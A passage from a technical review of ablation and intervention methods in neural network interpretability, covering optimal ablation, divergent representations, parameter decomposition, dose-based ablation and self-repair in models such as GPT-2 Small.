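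The number of examples averaged also matters. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit recovered more of the model's performance as the averaging dataset grew. The original study used about seven sentences per template. An average of seven still depends on which sentences were chosen, and replacing the component's value with it gives an expected squared change of 8/7 of the minimum, or about 14% higher.

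No dataset is best for every purpose. Averages over a narrow dataset are ordinary for the task, but using them as the baseline hides any computation that all the examples share. A broad dataset reveals that computation, though its averages may be unusual for the sentences being tested. Li and Subramani found that zero and mean ablation largely agreed, but they took their means over corrupted inputs for the task being tested, so their result doesn't show that zero ablation would agree with mean ablation based on general text.

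### Ordinary parts in an unusual combination

Researchers often prefer typical values because they expect these values to keep the network on-distribution, meaning in states that ordinary inputs produce. Miller and colleagues give this as a reason for using mean and resample ablation. But values that are ordinary one at a time can be very unusual together, as in the 1,000-neuron example.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this. In their simplest case, a state has two coordinates, and all the ordinary states of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two ordinary states, c + u and c + v. Build a new state with the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other:

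new state = c + (u₁, v₂)

The combined state (u₁, v₂) has a squared distance of u₁² + v₂² from the centre, so it falls outside the disc whenever that sum exceeds r². If u is (r, 0) and v is (0, r), both original states lie on the edge, but the combined state is at a distance of r√2, about 41% more than the radius. Some pair of ordinary states will combine into an unusual one unless the ordinary states fill a box with its sides parallel to the axes, because only in such a box can each coordinate vary freely whatever the others are. Resampling some neurons while leaving others alone combines states in this way.

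The mean is also not always a value the component ordinarily takes. It is when the values fill a disc, since the centre is inside the disc, but when they form a ring, the mean is in the empty middle.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions in real networks: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping values along a learned direction. In each case, the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states differ from one another. They stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods.

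### When divergence does harm

A state can be unusual without affecting later computation. If the next step uses only the sum of two coordinates, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other changes nothing after that step. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, but add that this depends on the claim being made. The same change would mislead someone studying what each coordinate contributes.

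Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in their term, when it activates a hidden pathway: a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Their example has a state of four numbers (a, b, c, d) feeding three ReLU neurons:

- neuron 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- neuron 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5 through neurons 1 and 2. Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. Neuron 3 is silent on all four states.

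Suppose a researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and scores 0.5, so the intervention seems to work. But the whole score comes from neuron 3, which the network does not normally use to recognise class A.

The example also shows what can go wrong with a mean. The average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This average leaves all three neurons silent and scores 0, so the network does not classify it as class A.

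An intervention can cause harm that appears only in contexts the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, C, and a number that the context supplies. The altered state gives the answer A when that number is 0.5 and C when it is 0.9, although no natural state gives C at 0.9. A researcher who tested only at 0.5 would notice nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the state and repeating it in several contexts, but they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

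### A benchmark for detecting harmful divergence

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (September 2026) tested possible detectors by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then intervened on the residual stream about 1.4 million times, trying to switch a verb between singular and plural or a pronoun between "he" and "she". Whenever an intervention produced the intended answer, they turned off the planted pathway. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

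The obvious check is to measure how far the altered state is from the nearest natural ones. Liu and Chen compared this with a test they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution, which reruns the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer. The test measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards combinations found in natural runs.

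Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks. In the right-hand column, the planted pathway uses 128 existing neurons, each staying within its natural range.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their natural range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
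| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Restoring natural combinations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Closeness to natural states is poor evidence that an intervention worked as intended, and distance from them was often a worse predictor than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one.

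The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because those pathways produce exactly what the test detects. Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check and the right-hand column as the informative case. No detector in that column was reliable across models, and none was reliably better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen.

They also looked for the problem in unmodified models. For standard interventions, such as replacing the whole stream at one position with its value from another prompt, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a search in Qwen for an effective direction, with the most obvious directions excluded. In one setting of the verb task, 49 of its 154 successes depended heavily on such neurons.

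The low rates are only partly reassuring. On the planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unnatural. Mean ablation and the partial resampling in the disc example are likely to produce such combinations, and Liu and Chen tested neither.

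## Rest as a value that carries no information about the input

Both an average value and a value taken from another sentence can give later layers misleading information. Li and Janson therefore first define what an ablation should measure, then derive the replacement value from that definition.

### The question behind an ablation

They ask how well a model could have performed a task without the component, and they break this question into four requirements:

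- Performance means closeness to the intact model's own predictions, averaged over the task's inputs.
- The researcher changes only the component's value and leaves the rest of the model as it was.
- The replacement is statistically independent of the input, so it gives no clue about which input the model is processing.
- Among all replacements that meet these conditions, the right one is the one that does the least damage.

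Zero, mean and resample ablation all aim to make a component's value independent of the input, but some other interventions do not. For example, researchers often add random noise to the words that name the subject to find where a model stores facts, and a noisy word still carries some information about the original. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson found that noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the subject with a trained constant cut it to 8.7%.

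A mean can still carry information about the input. Sentences in the indirect object task differ in length, so the longest sentence may be the only one that reaches its last position, and the mean there is then just that sentence's own value. Li and Janson pooled the later positions to avoid this.

They choose the least damaging replacement because of what the extra damage from any other would mean. If two replacements both remove all information about the input but one does more harm, the loss of information can't explain the difference. Li and Janson distinguish two sources of damage:

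- **Deletion** is damage from losing the information that the component carried.
- **Spoofing** is damage from misleading information in the replacement. The model may process the input as if it were a different one, or the replacement may conflict with what other components convey and put later layers in a state that never arose in training.

Suppose a component outputs 4 on three-quarters of a task's inputs and −4 on the rest. The logistic function converts this output into the model's probability of answering "yes", which is 98% for 4 and 2% for −4. The loss is the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' probabilities, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more.

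| Replacement | Value inserted | Probability of "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 4 or −4 | 98% or 2% | 1.45 |
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Mean | 2 | 88% | 0.55 |
| Optimal | 1.05 | 74% | 0.48 |

The optimal constant produces a probability of 74%, which is the average of the intact model's probabilities and the best prediction possible without knowing the input. Resample ablation removes no more information, but on 37.5% of runs it inserts the wrong sign and makes the model confident in the wrong answer. Two-thirds of the loss from resample ablation is spoofing, on Li and Janson's account.

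### The best constant

Li and Janson define the optimal constant a* as

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, L is the loss, and E is the average over the task's inputs. The loss gap is how much ablation raises the loss.

Their proof that no input-independent replacement does less damage is short:

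1. Write g(a) for the average loss when the component is set to the constant a.
2. Now let the replacement be random but independent of the input. On the runs where it happens to equal a, the mix of inputs is the same as usual, so the average loss on those runs is g(a).
3. The overall loss is therefore an average of values of g, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them, which is g(a*).

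In the example, g(4) is 0.96 and g(−4) is 2.89. Resampling inserts 4 three times as often as −4, which gives the 1.45 in the table. The proof doesn't cover a replacement taken from a paired input, because that value varies with the original input and step 2 fails.

Optimal ablation gives a unique smallest loss gap, but more than one constant may achieve it, so Li and Janson's description of the method as the unique answer to their question holds only for the gap. If later layers don't use a component's output, for example, every constant gives a gap of zero. Optimal ablation is therefore better suited to measuring a component's importance than to identifying its resting state.

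There is no general formula for the constant, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean on the task and repeatedly adjust the constant to lower the loss on small batches of inputs, keeping the model's weights fixed. For attention heads, they train a constant inserted before the head's second matrix, so the replacement can't write in directions that the head can't. The search may miss the true minimum, in which case the measured gap is larger than the smallest one possible.

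### The comparison on indirect objects

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, one at a time, on the indirect object task. They compared the results with those of counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods because the two sentences share most of their words, so the replacement rarely conflicts with the rest of the model's state.

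| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation could have been avoided without giving the model any more information about the input. By Li and Janson's definition, all of this avoidable damage is spoofing.

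The rank correlations are weaker evidence. They show that optimal ablation ranks the components much as counterfactual ablation does, which supports optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard. The two methods give similar gaps for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal one, so counterfactual ablation must produce a much larger gap for some components.

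### When the least damaging value isn't idle

The best constant depends on the task. If 4 and −4 were equally common in the example, the best constant would be 0 instead of 1.05, even though the component and the model would be the same.

The optimal constant value for a component also depends on the loss. Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal whenever the loss is squared error and the rest of the model uses the component linearly, with coefficients that don't depend on the component's value.

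Another choice is whether to compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's predictions or with the correct answers. Li and Janson describe a model that finds a good answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions but doesn't make them better or worse on average. The source of the noise matters when the comparison is with the intact model's predictions, but not when it is with the correct answers. An ablated model can match the correct answers better than the intact model does, so a constant trained on those answers might correct the model's mistakes. Comparing with the intact model's predictions avoids this, since no ablated model can match them better than the intact model does.

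A constant that carries no information about the particular input can still carry information about the task. Optimal ablation, like ablation with a mean taken over the task, therefore can't detect a contribution that every input needs, such as a constant signal that a name comes next.

The constant may also be a value that the component never takes, like 1.05 in the example. Li and Janson do not count this as a fault in itself. They point out that the neurons in a layer are so closely related that changing almost any one of them alone gives a combination the model never produces. They care instead about how later layers respond.

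A low loss doesn't show that the model reached its answer in the usual way. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring dormant mechanisms into use, but think a model is unlikely to have many of them for a complex task because redundancy wastes capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small show some redundancy even in the paper's main test case.

Some components may have no neutral value. If the model in the example responded only to the sign of the number, almost any constant would make it confidently answer "yes" or "no". The optimal gap would then include unavoidable spoofing, so it's safer to treat the gap as an upper limit on the damage from deletion.

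Training with dropout can make zero a neutral value, because later layers learn to treat it as a sign that a part is missing. Li and Janson accept that this makes zero ablation a more accurate measure of deletion. But retraining produces a different model, and dropout encourages that model to spread each computation across many components, which makes the components harder to tell apart.

### Ablating many components together

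The best constant for one component can depend on which others are ablated. A circuit search that tests connections one by one would therefore have to retrain all the constants for every candidate circuit. Li and Janson instead train the constants and the choice of connections at the same time.

One experiment compared circuits for the indirect object task that kept 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections. Circuits with optimal constants on all the other connections had a loss 32% lower than circuits found and tested with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with the mean, and 88% lower than with resampling.

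The circuit that researchers had worked out by hand also compared better under optimal ablation. The best automatically discovered circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the manual one had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson conclude that those methods had exaggerated the manual circuit's shortcomings through spoofing. Another possibility is that the trained constants made up for some of what the circuit lacked.

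Later tests were less favourable. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained the constants separately from the circuits to save computation. In GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, the resulting circuits had an average distance of 0.30 from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best, compared with 0.29 for circuits found with mean ablation and 0.03 for those found with counterfactual ablation. The benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found that way. When the researchers used a model with a known circuit and scored how well each method picked out its connections, counterfactual ablation scored lowest, at 0.73, compared with 0.78 for mean ablation and 0.77 for optimal constants, where 1 is perfect. These results may understate the full method, which trains constants and circuits together. The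 method is also slow, since even the separate training took too long on the larger models.

A circuit can have a low average loss and still miss much of what the model does. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They replaced everything outside the manual indirect object circuit with optimal constants. The circuit then agreed with GPT-2 Small on essentially all the prompts the model got right, but on only 10% of those it got wrong. The test allowed only two answers, so the circuit was correct on the other 90% of the prompts the model got wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit reproduced 15% of the model's errors, so the trained constants are not the main reason it missed most of them.

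The missing heads were active on those prompts. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and token position and kept mean ablation elsewhere, the circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors on new prompts instead of 14%. Its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. GPT-2 Small rarely makes mistakes on this task, so those heads have little effect on an average over all prompts.

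### Inactivity without a resting value

One can also define inactivity separately for each input instead of looking for a neutral value. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) counts part of a network as inactive on an input if scaling it to any strength between full and zero doesn't change the output.

They apply this definition to weights instead of activations. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the matrix's input and writes one direction in its output. On a given input, each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, and they multiply it by

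mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.95, the subcomponent can lose at most 5% of its strength, and if g is 1, it must stay intact. The model's output has to remain approximately the same for every possible choice of r, across all subcomponents at once.

This is stricter than zero ablation in two ways. First, it includes partial removal. Suppose a component outputs 4 and the next step computes how far the output is from 2. The answer is 2, and it's still 2 if the output is set to zero, so zero ablation shows no effect. Scaling the output to half strength changes the answer to 0, which shows that the next step uses the component's output.

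Second, it includes every combination of removals. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both count as active.

Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random ones. They train a small function to predict each subcomponent's importance and penalise it for high predictions, so that it marks subcomponents as removable whenever possible. They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compressed five input features into two numbers. Of the 20 subcomponents available, the method found five, one for each feature, and left the other 15 close to zero.

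### How much difference counts as none?

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found that testing random combinations of supposedly inactive subcomponents missed some very damaging ones, so they added an adversary that uses gradients to search for the most harmful way to remove these subcomponents.

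The final decomposition had about 10,000 usable subcomponents, of which an average of 205 had importance above zero at each token position. Keeping only these did not fully preserve the model's performance. Its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had already reached after about 12% of its training.

The adversary could still do great damage by removing only subcomponents that counted as inactive. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

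Requiring resistance to every combination of removals may be too strict. Imagine 1,000 unused parts, half of which add 0.01 to a logit and half of which subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, and removing any one of them hardly matters, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues want to count such parts as inactive, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals across a batch of inputs. This stops it from exploiting the random noise in a single input. They suggest requiring resistance only to the combinations that researchers are likely to use, but say they have no fully satisfying answer.

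Redundancy causes a different problem. If either of two subcomponents can do a job alone, either can be removed completely as long as the other stays. At least one has to count as active, but the definition doesn't determine which. Backup attention heads raise a similar problem.

A subcomponent can also respond strongly to an input without affecting the output, because later layers suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore report a second measure alongside causal importance. This measure multiplies how strongly the input matches the direction the subcomponent reads by the size of what the subcomponent writes. Many more subcomponents are active by this measure than by causal importance.

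### What scaling to zero still assumes

Parameter decomposition avoids some of the problems with optimal ablation. It doesn't require estimating a replacement constant, and the same subcomponent can be active on one input and inactive on another. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they don't need to choose a baseline for activations because they work with weights.

Zero still has a special role. Multiplying a subcomponent's weights by zero sets its contribution to zero, and whether that changes anything can depend on where the matrix's input has its zero point. The earlier equation y = 3h + 1 is equivalent to y = 3h′ − 14, where h′ = h + 5. On an input where h is 0, scaling the weight 3 to zero leaves y at 1 in the first version, so the weight is inactive. In the second version, h′ is 5 and the same scaling changes y from 1 to −14, so the weight is active.

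Including biases in the decomposition could solve this. In the second version, a subcomponent that combined the weight 3 with −15 of the bias would contribute 3h′ − 15. This is zero when h′ is 5, so the subcomponent would be inactive on the same inputs as the weight in the first version. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) note that one can treat a bias as an extra column of a weight matrix, but they leave this for later work and count biases as active on every input.

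The assumption about zero is easier to defend in the language model decomposed in 2026, because that model uses RMSNorm, which fixes the zero point of the residual stream. This defense applies only to the matrices that read from the stream. The matrices that write to it take neuron activations or averaged value vectors as input, so the assumption needs a separate justification for them.

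## Rest as the midpoint between two contrasting inputs

Some researchers define a resting state relative to a single question, such as whether a statement is true. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 on "Paris is the capital of France" and 2 on "Rome is the capital of France". Setting it to the midpoint, 3, on both statements removes its information about which one is true but keeps whatever the statements share, such as their topic. But 3 is neutral only for that question. If the neuron's value is 10 on a French translation of the first statement, then 7 is its neutral value for whether a statement is in English or French.

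### Borrowing a value from a matched input

Counterfactual ablation pairs each input with a second input that differs only in what the task depends on, and replaces the component's value on the first with its value on the second. In the indirect object task, the second input uses new names and repeats none of them, so it has no right answer. The replacement value therefore shouldn't favour either of the original names.

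Researchers have to devise these partner texts separately for each task, and they work best when the two texts match token for token in all but a few places. Li and Janson warn that devising them may be difficult or impossible for some tasks, especially for more general behaviours. Changing the names in a sentence about a gift is easy, but to study how the model writes clear prose, it's unclear what a paragraph's partner should be.

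A value borrowed from the contrasting input can also preserve information about the original input. If a head's output depends only on which template a sentence follows, it is the same for two sentences that share a template, so counterfactual ablation doesn't change it, however much the model relies on it. Mean ablation over many templates would remove the information about the template.

Other studies use a partner with the opposite answer, as in the example of Paris and Rome. The borrowed value then carries the signal for the wrong answer instead of being neutral, so the measured damage includes spoofing.

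### A scale from one answer to the other

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* places all these replacements on one scale. For an input and a partner with the opposite answer, let m be the midpoint of the component's two values, and let D be the contrast, which is its value on the partner minus its value on the input itself. Setting the component to v then gives

dose = 2(m − v) / D

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In the example, m is 3, and D is −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one.

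| Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −3 | +3 |

Zero ablation stops this neuron from distinguishing the two statements, but it also pushes the model towards "false" on both. On the true statement, it lowers the neuron from 4 to 0, twice the distance to the false statement's value of 2. On the false statement, it lowers the neuron from 2 to 0, which exaggerates the existing signal. Setting the neuron to 3, the midpoint, would remove the distinction without pushing the model towards either answer.

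### Neurons that push against the answer

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model read a statement and answered "True" or "False". The researchers took about 1,200 known facts and made a false partner for each by substituting another answer of the same kind. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They scored each verdict by the gap between the average logits of the right and wrong answer words.

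Giving the core neurons, one in Llama and two in each of the other models, the values they had on the contrasting input reduced the total gap by 52.7% to 56.6%. In Llama, the gap fell from 7.78 to 3.67, so the model still favoured the right answer on average. A swap adds the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so setting the neurons to their midpoints would probably have reduced the gap by less.

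The researchers then looked at later components that could respond to the core. They used only the weights to select components whose output vectors raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Of these, 81 came late enough in the network to read the core's output. Most were neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks.

To measure what such a component contributed at a given dose, they replaced its value with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much the verdict gap shrank. In the partner run, they set the core to the mirror-image dose. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. The proposed law is a straight line:

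contribution = own part + slope × dose

For one neuron in Mistral, the own part is −0.39 and the slope is −0.40. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 with the core at its midpoint, and about zero with the core fully swapped. The neuron therefore works against the right answer in the intact model and stops doing so once the core is fully swapped. It isn't idle even at the core's midpoint, because its own part doesn't change with the dose.

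Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. The researchers call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They selected these components for their connection with truth words, so the ratio may not hold for others.

A response can have a nonzero slope and still be curved. To test for straightness, the researchers fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a component's full range. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' weighted squared error. The responses are smooth but slightly curved.

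The slopes also tended to be steeper when a core neuron's output vector more closely matched the weights through which a later component reads the stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it tracked the component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracked the slope's steepness.

### Where the usual ablations land

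A researcher who inserts a constant doesn't choose the dose, because it depends on the pair of inputs. Suppose mean ablation replaces a neuron's value with a reference mean of 2.5. If the neuron's values on a pair are 4 and 2, the midpoint is 3 and the dose on the first input is −0.5. If the values are 3.1 and 2.9, the midpoint is still 3, but the dose is −5 because the contrast is a tenth as large. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports doses as large as 5.1 from mean ablation.

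A dose this large can still be a small intervention, because the dose is a ratio and can be large when the two inputs barely differ. In the second pair, the neuron moves only 0.6, from 3.1 to 2.5, compared with 1.5 in the first pair.

Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements. If three-quarters of them are true, the average dose is +0.5 on true statements, which leaves half of the signal in place, and −0.5 on false statements, which partly reverses the signal. Zero ablation has a dose of 2m/D, so it is neutral only for pairs whose midpoint is zero.

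Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near +1 when the drawn statement has the same answer as the original and near −1 when it has the opposite answer. The average dose is neutral, but almost no single run is. If the values come from general text instead, the doses centre on the dose that corresponds to the component's average on that text. When that average is near zero, this amounts to zero ablation with added noise.

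The same researchers measured mean ablation on this scale for two Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small, using pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. The median dose was 0.03 for the first head and 0.00 for the second, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of pairs for the first head and 8% for the second. Mean ablation can therefore be a quite different intervention on two heads that have the same function and nearly the same median dose.

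### Do other components take over?

When researchers remove an important component, others often seem to compensate, an effect called self-repair. The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small are the standard example. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also describes two later studies. McGrath and colleagues found that layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for one another, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to LayerNorm, which can enlarge what remains after a removal, and partly to late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

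Measurements at several doses show that the neuron described above opposes the answer in proportion to the signal from the Mistral model's core. When the core moves from its normal value to its midpoint, the signal weakens and the neuron's contribution goes from −0.79 to −0.39. A researcher who compared only these two states might infer from the recovery of 0.40 that the neuron had switched on to help, because a single deletion can't distinguish help from weaker opposition.

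The researchers repeated the test on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. They varied two Name Mover Heads in layer 9 and examined the known circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten, including five backup heads, followed the law with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier work had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. Another suppressing head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they varied the first suppressing head together with the core.

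*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides separate evidence of a gradual response. It weakened all three main Name Mover Heads in steps and measured how much the logit difference then fell when a backup head was also removed.

| Share of the main heads' output removed | Average further loss from removing a backup head |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

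The backups' importance rises almost in a straight line, with no sign of a threshold, even though the paper describes them as dormant. This fits the law well, although averaging over eight heads could hide a threshold in one of them.

The two accounts are closer than their vocabulary suggests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a simple model of a perfectly dormant backup, which contributes nothing when the main component is present and replaces it completely when it is absent. If q is the strength of the main component, from 1 down to 0, the backup contributes 1 − q. Removing the backup from the intact model has no effect, so it looks irrelevant. But its contribution has a constant, nonzero slope in q, so under the dose account the two components are coupled even while the backup is dormant.

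"Opposition" is also a misleading word for some of these heads. The eight backups together added 0.57 to the logit difference while the main heads were intact, so their combined effect favoured the right name. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens.

### How much of the repair the backups carry

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing the three main heads removed a direct contribution of 2.52, but the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the backups rose by 1.11, to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. Those 133 include the suppressing head with the steep slope, so part of the recovery may come from less suppression, along with extra copying by the backups.

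To test whether the backups' response mattered, the researchers removed the main heads and held the eight backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads the same way lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this figure varied widely between sets of prompts. The backups help the model recover, but this test doesn't measure exactly how much of the recovery each head provides, because other heads can respond when the backups can't.

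The response also depends on which heads are removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads for those that matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by how much more important they become after a removal. When the researchers removed the matched trios, this method scored 0.40 at ranking the known backups, slightly worse than chance, compared with about 0.94 when they removed the main heads.

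Results for individual heads are less settled. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing the main heads tripled the direct contribution of one backup head in layer 10, from 0.07 to 0.21. In the dose experiments, the same head's slope was −0.012, not reliably different from zero. The experiments differ in how many main heads they changed, what they inserted and how they measured a contribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that all ten later heads had reliable slopes with a different reference value.

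### The share due to normalisation

The two studies measured how much of the apparent repair comes from rescaling, each under a different intervention.

For the true/false task, the researchers tracked how the final normalisation changed with the dose in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In three strongly responding neurons, one per model, this rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half of the cases checked it would have moved the contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change. Rescaling also can't explain why all three neurons switched from opposition to support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

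*Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that this result doesn't apply to deletion. Swapping a neuron's value for its partner's adds a new signal to the stream, whereas deleting a large contribution tends to shrink the stream, so the remaining contributions become larger relative to it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested deletion directly by recording the number by which each LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small divided its input during a normal run, then reusing those numbers after zeroing heads. The known backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, so normalisation contributes to self-repair in this circuit but accounts for only about a fifth of that growth. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, which made the backups easier to pick out, and the ranking score rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

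### Where the midpoint stops being useful

If a component has the same value on both inputs, D is zero and the dose is undefined, even if the component is essential for both. With more than two possible answers, a single number may no longer describe an intervention for every later component, because each can respond to a different difference among the answers.

The law also covers only doses between −1 and +1. Beyond a full swap, most responses flatten out, and only 10 of the 68 components with reliable slopes stayed on their lines. The zero ablation in the first example has a dose of −3, so the law can't predict its effect.

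The evidence comes mainly from one question with a one-word answer, and from components chosen for their connection with that question. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* leaves open whether some components respond only after a removal. Such a component would have a slope near zero around a dose of +1 and would start contributing only once the core's signal had weakened enough.

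## When an MLP neuron is off

Defining rest as a midpoint requires two contrasting inputs. A neuron that uses a rectifier has a simpler resting state, because it is on only when its input is above a threshold. Most current language models use smoother activation functions, so a neuron that is nominally off still has a small output.

### What a neuron writes below its threshold

A ReLU neuron adds nothing to the residual stream when its total input (its weighted sum plus its bias) is negative. GELU multiplies the total input by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below it. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies the total input by the logistic function of that input.

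| Total input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1.2 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

When its total is −1.2, a GELU neuron adds −0.14 times its output vector, a small push opposite to the one it gives when it fires. The push is largest, at −0.17, for totals near −0.75, and shrinks as the total falls further. Every total between −1.2 and −0.4 gives an output between −0.14 and −0.17, so if a neuron's totals usually fall in that range, peak ablation would insert about −0.15 instead of zero.

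A gated neuron applies its activation function to one number, the gate, and multiplies the result by a second number that doesn't pass through the function. The version with SiLU is called SwiGLU.

| Total input to the gate | Second number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 2 | −0.6 |
| −1.2 | −10 | 2.8 |

Whether a neuron's gate is above its threshold doesn't determine whether the neuron produces an output. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a weakly negative gate reverses the sign of the neuron's output. They also note that flipping the signs of both the second set of weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Whether an activation is 5.7 or −5.7 is therefore a convention, but an activation of zero stays zero when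 the signs are flipped.

### Whether the small outputs matter

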